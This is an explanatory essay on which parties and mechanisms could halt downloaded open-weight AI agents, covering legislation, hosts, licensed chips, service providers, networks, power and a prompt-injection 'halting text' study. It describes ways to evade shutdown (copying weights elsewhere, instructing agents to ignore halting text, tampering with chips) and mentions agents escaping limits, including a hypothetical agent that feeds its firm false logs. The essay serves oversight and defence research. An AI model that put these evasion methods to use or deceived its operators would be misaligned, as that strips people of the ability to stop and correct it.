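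The text published by the Office of Rep. Lieu also directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider how a model's weights "are made available" when it updates the bill's definitions each year. The department might use this to extend the bill to developers of open-weight models. It could then require them to report incidents they learned of, but changing the definitions would not give them a way to stop copies that other people are running.

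California's vetoed S.B. 1047, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, had a similar limit in different wording. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all copies and modified versions "controlled by" the developer. If a stranger downloaded a covered model, spent $1,000 on fine-tuning it and ran the result at home, the original developer would not have had to be able to shut it down. The stranger would not have had to either, because the bill did not count someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer.

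S.B. 1047's wording is better in one respect because its coverage is based on whether the developer controls a model. It would therefore have covered a model that a developer was still training or using only inside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, which leaves out an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

The EU places more responsibility on people who modify a model. Under the code of practice for the EU AI Act, as Tse and colleagues describe it, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators can then hold that person responsible, if they can identify them. Tse and colleagues say it is still an open question who is responsible when people modify a model for harmful purposes after its release.

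### The case for open weights

A developer that can't stop a downloaded copy also can't take it away from its users. AISI counts this among the benefits of open-weight models, which give users a dependable base that providers can't change or discontinue. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers had to switch models the same evening. A hospital or shop running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been affected, but it would have to maintain its own machines, which can also fail.

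This independence also protects users from a government or company that misuses its power to switch models off. Anyone who thinks the June order was unjustified has a reason to want some capable models that such orders can't reach, though the same models give people who think a future order might be justified a reason to worry. Both views depend on the fact that the developer can't switch off downloaded models, so neither refutes the argument at the start of this section.

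Outside researchers also benefit from open weights, because some studies of why models behave as they do need activations and weights that hosted services don't normally provide. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Defenders can use open-weight models when commercial ones refuse to help, as Hugging Face did while investigating the July break-in. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors their use.

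Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes loss of control worse than with closed models, and they leave loss of control out of their framework for now. The best-documented cases of agents escaping their limits do involve closed models at large companies. But one of the two organisations behind the framework develops open-weight models. The evidence is also uneven, because OpenAI could search millions of stored runs after the Hugging Face break-in and nobody can do that for downloaded copies.

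Open weights give whoever runs the copy more control over stopping an agent. A shop that runs its own copy can end the model and program at once, without asking a supplier. It can decide how long to keep logs, and it doesn't have to send customers' complaints to another company. It can also train probes on the model's activations and use them to stop a reply while the model is producing it, which few customers of a hosted service can do.

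These controls work for an operator who notices the trouble and wants it to end. The shop can stop an agent that is giving its money away, and has reason to. It could also stop its copy from sending fraudulent emails to strangers, but it would have less reason to if the emails cost it nothing. A criminal who had set up the fraud on purpose would have the same controls as the shop but no reason to use them.

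## What can stop a downloaded copy

Suppose a criminal downloads a model, connects it to an agent program and sets the agent to defraud a shop's customers. The agent emails them in the shop's name, offers a refund and sends them to a fake website that asks for their card details. The model's developer has no way to stop it. But the agent needs a machine, a network connection, an email account and a web address, and other people usually control some of these.

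| What someone could do | Who has to act | What it stops | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the program | Operator | The whole agent | Agents whose operators are criminal, absent or deceived |
| Shut down the rented machine | Cloud company | Everything running on it | Copies at other companies or in people's homes |
| Refuse to renew a chip's licence | Whoever holds the licensing key | All work on that chip | Chips already sold, and personal computers |
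| Put text in web pages that leads agents to halt | Website owners | Some of the agents that read it | Agents whose operators have prepared for it |
| Close accounts and refuse requests | Each service the agent uses | Its actions at that service | Its actions everywhere else |
| Disconnect the machine from the network | Internet provider or data centre | Contact with the outside world | Work on the machine itself |
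| Cut the electricity | Electricity company, usually under an order | Everything in the building | Sites with backup power, and copies elsewhere |

### The operator and the host

In most accidents, whoever runs the copy can end the program at once. But some operators don't know that anything is wrong. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm runs for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while giving the firm false logs. Other operators may have lost interest, and an agent left on a rented server can keep running until the payment card expires.

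If the operator won't act, the next party to ask is the host. The shop could get the fraud agent shut down like this:

1. A customer forwards one of the emails, and the shop looks up the internet address of the fake website or the sending machine.
2. Public records show which company holds that address.
3. The company checks which of its customers was using the address at the time.
4. It saves a copy of the machine's disk for investigators, shuts the machine down and suspends the customer's account.

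The company doesn't need to know that the machine is running an AI model, and often won't know. It can measure how hard the processors are working and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally inspect what its customers run. It therefore depends on complaints and may never find a copy that nobody has complained about.

Hosts could also check customers' identities before renting them anything. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work websites, all of which an escaped agent might use to gain resources. A criminal with stolen documents may still pass these checks.

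Shutting down one machine achieves little if the operator has another. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a 500-gigabyte model to a second company's servers takes less than seven minutes, and a careful criminal would have made the copy before the shutdown. Stopping that copy requires a separate complaint and investigation at the second company.

### How size decides how many hosts matter

The number of companies that might be hosting a copy depends mainly on how much memory the model needs. The weights take up

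memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

so a model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, fills 1,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 gigabytes.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | 80-gigabyte processors needed to hold them | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1,400 GB | 18 | Several linked servers |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | One large server |
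| 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | A small rented server or a powerful workstation |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | A good personal computer |

These are minimums, because the machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. An operator who accepts slower answers can use fewer processors by keeping some of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk.

Most people who want to run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed will rent the hardware. This isn't very expensive, since seven processors at $3 an hour each would cost about $500 a day. But renting requires an account and a payment, and the rental company can take the machine offline. There are few enough of these companies that a government or a group of developers could keep a list of whom to call.

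Anyone who owns a good computer could host a 30-billion-parameter model, so a list of possible hosts would not help. The host is also usually the operator.

Hosts are therefore most useful against the most capable copies. They would matter a great deal if someone were using a very large model to break into hospital computer systems. The fraud agent is harder for them to stop, because a much smaller model can write convincing emails and fill in forms. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and harder to notice than those that could train one.

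### Chips that need a renewed licence

A licence check is much harder to remove from a processor than from software. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes data-centre chips that work only with a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. When the licence runs out, the chip could shut down or run at reduced capacity, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

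Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a detailed design. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block performs some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data. The check works as follows:

1. A block generates a long random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
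3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so restarting it doesn't help the owner either. Because nobody has to send a stop signal, the design could work on a smuggled chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

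Refusing to renew a licence would be a slow way to stop an agent, though. If each licence lasted a day and the authoriser refused the next one, the fraud agent could run for up to 24 more hours and, at 2 emails a second, send up to 172,800 more emails. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but Petrie recommends making them long enough, perhaps days, to survive a broken connection between honest owners and the authoriser.

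### What exists today

CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers don't typically design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop features that could.

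Firmware, the basic software inside a chip, would be quicker to change. In the earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie aimed for a licence check that companies could deploy within a year, ideally as an update to chips they had already sold. Petrie now warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat such a check, which is why the newer design has thousands of blocks.

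The closest tool in wide use locates chips but doesn't stop them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors and estimates whether they are in an authorised place partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that the tool is not a remote shut-off system and that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

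The main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is also about location. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster has told Reuters that he wants rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. However, the draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and it excludes consumer hardware.

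### Objections to licensed chips

A new design would not affect chips already sold, and Petrie expects that designing new chips and replacing the old ones would take years. Growth in the industry would help a little. If the world's AI computing power grew tenfold after licensed chips arrived, and every new chip had the mechanism, the old chips would provide only a tenth of the total. But a trillion-parameter model needs only seven chips, and a vast number of old ones would remain.

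The same number weakens Petrie's answer to tampering. An attacker would have to disable most of a chip's security blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which would be extremely hard to do on many chips. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, even by a secret project with a billion dollars. That threshold makes sense if the worry is someone training a powerful new model, but someone who wants to run a downloaded one could spend months tampering with a handful of chips.

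Licensing would also give enormous power to whoever held the keys. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more centralised system, in which a central authority oversees renewals and the parties involved can refuse them when they judge the risk too high. A government that could switch off its rivals' data centres would be tempted to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and few countries would want to buy chips that another country could disable.

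Finally, the switch could fail to stop an agent or could stop legitimate work. A thief with the secret keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips that need them. Backups and separate keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage. Even a correct refusal to license a chip would halt everything on it, so a hospital's software could stop along with the fraud agent if both used the same processor. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models instead. But a list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because an operator can change a model's weights slightly by fine-tuning it. A list of permitted models would require somebody to approve every model anyone wanted to run.

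### What a coordinated halt would need

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider what measures governments would need if they decided together to halt dangerous AI development and use. They rate how ready each measure is. A "high" rating means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means the measure lacks even a working prototype.

| Purpose | Rated high | Rated low |
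|---|---|---|
| Finding the chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Chips that report their own location securely |
| Controlling what chips do | Restrictions at the data centre, such as switching chips off | Controls inside the chip; monitoring by software; restrictions on personal computers |
| Keeping models from spreading | Limiting open releases; giving access only to selected users | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that nobody can fine-tune |

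The ratings date from July 2025, and the one for location seems to be going out of date, given Nvidia's tool, but the broader pattern still holds. If governments agreed to, they could carry out most of the highly rated measures with inspectors, customs records and the cooperation of the owners of a few hundred large buildings. The low ratings mostly concern copies that this approach can't reach, because they are on personal computers or on chips whose location nobody knows.

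Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down a dangerous system is technically fairly straightforward if it is running only in data centres, but that finding every copy could be "effectively impossible" if it has spread to personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest further research into measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, but they don't know whether these would work. In most imaginable incidents, including refund fraud on any scale, such measures would do far more harm than the agent.

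A more modest suggestion is to prepare the systems an agent might damage. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Barnett and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for power grids and supply chains, which would limit the damage without anyone having to find the agent.

### Text that leads an agent to halt

A website's owner can't access the machine an agent runs on, but the agent's model reads the website. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, putting instructions for the model in a page or document. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether defenders could use prompt injection to make an agent stop.

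The researchers' benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 prompts for harmful tasks on test websites, such as collecting personal data, harassing people or scanning a site for weaknesses. They placed a halting text in the second page each agent opened, and counted a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it read the text, before doing anything harmful. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model had already refused on its own.

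They tried four kinds of halting text, and also gave each one to an agent doing 250 legitimate tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 78.7% of its tasks when the pages contained no halting text.

| Kind of text | Harmful runs halted, on average | Legitimate tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| A handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |
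| A text found by automated search (AutoGuard) | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The highest halting rate was 98%, for AutoGuard against Grok 4.3 in an agent that could process images. But Grok 4.3 is a hosted model, so its developer can cut the agent off anyway. Halting rates were much lower for models that someone can run at home. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2, 26% for the open-weight Qwen 3.6 and 9% for the open-weight Gemma 4. Both open-weight models have between 30 and 35 billion parameters.

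Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen without its safety training. The legal warning almost never stopped it, but AutoGuard's text did in 39% of runs. They argue that removing the training makes a model comply with harmful requests from its user but doesn't change its tendency to follow instructions in web pages.

An operator can defend against all of this. In one set of runs, a paragraph in the agent's own instructions told it to ignore any halting messages. AutoGuard's success rate fell from 57% to 16%, and the handwritten command's fell from 63% to 8%. An operator could also have the agent program remove hidden text before the model reads a page, or restart the run whenever the model halts. Honest developers are working hard to make agents ignore instructions in web pages, because such instructions can be used to steal their users' data, and any method that works for them will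 also work for a criminal operator.

The damage to legitimate agents is a more immediate problem. A shop that put the handwritten command on every page would stop nearly every customer's shopping assistant. Lee and colleagues suggest using these texts only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment or bulk data export pages. They describe their four texts as starting points rather than finished defences.

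The success rates also overstate how well the text would work in practice, because the researchers made sure that every agent received it. Otherwise, an agent might never open the page, or its program might cut the text off. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and measured whether an agent halted rather than how much harm this prevented. A halting text is easy to add and may stop a careless operator's agent, but it is unreliable against an operator who expects it.

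### The services an agent acts on

The fraud agent can't harm anyone without an email provider to carry its messages, a domain registrar to keep its web address working and a bank to receive the money. Any of them can refuse service without knowing whether a person, a script or an AI model is behind the account. Hugging Face defended itself this way in July, before anyone knew whose agents were attacking it.

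Criminals respond by opening new accounts, which an agent can do quickly. The average number of accounts it has working at any moment is

working accounts = accounts opened per hour × hours each one lasts

Slowing down new accounts and closing bad ones faster multiply each other's effect, because the average number of working accounts an agent has is the rate at which it opens them times how long each one lasts. If the agent opens six email accounts an hour and the provider closes each after an hour, it has about six at any time. If the provider closes them after five minutes, the average falls to half an account. Requiring a new phone number for each account might cut the opening rate to one a day, and then the agent would have a working account only about 4% of the time, even if each lasted an hour.

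A service that blocks an agent's internet address can shut out innocent customers, because thousands of people may share one address. The agent can also move to another address in seconds. Blocking works better when it is tied to something harder to replace, such as a bank account in a verified name.

Each service can block an agent only from using that service. If the email provider closes the fraud agent's accounts, the agent can send text messages instead. Services also can't stop work that never leaves the operator's machine, such as searching stolen files for passwords.

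### Networks and electricity

Internet providers can disconnect a machine or a whole data centre. This stops every attack on outsiders at once, but the model keeps running and can resume the attacks when it gets a connection. Colgan and colleagues point out that a large site may have connections through several companies, and missing one would leave the agent online. They describe the legal powers to compel a disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. Perez proposes a new emergency power to order halts at this level of the infrastructure.

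Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to a data centre fast enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Data centres also have generators and batteries, because their customers pay for uninterrupted power. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid, so someone would still have to go into the building and switch the machines off.

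Both methods need to know where the agent is, and both fail if it can restart elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order.

### The Conficker worm

Companies have worked together before to contain harmful software on other people's computers. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Nobody could ask all the owners to clean their machines, and most didn't know they were infected.

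Each day, infected machines looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses that the worm calculated from the date. Its creators had to register only one to take control. But researchers worked out the calculation, so they could produce each day's list in advance. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses announced that they would voluntarily block or register the addresses before the worm's creators could use them.

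The authors responded with a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred national and general domains such as .com. The volunteers then had to persuade registries around the world to join in, and most did. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and in April the authors used this to install software for sending spam and selling fake virus protection. In its own review, the group later said that its greatest success was keeping the authors from controlling the network and its greatest failure was not cleaning the infected machines, millions of which were still infected years later.

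Similar cooperation could work against the fraud agent. Registries could block its web addresses, email providers could share the text of its messages, and banks could share details of the accounts it uses. The companies would need to agree on contacts and procedures beforehand, because the Conficker group took about three months to announce its plan, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a few days.

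The comparison with Conficker fails where the volunteers did best, which was in blocking its instructions. Every copy of Conficker had to get instructions from its creators, so the volunteers had one thing to block. Copies of a downloaded model belong to many unconnected people and have no shared address. An infected machine that lost contact with Conficker's creators could do little except wait, whereas an agent with its own model can decide on its next step without hearing from anyone.
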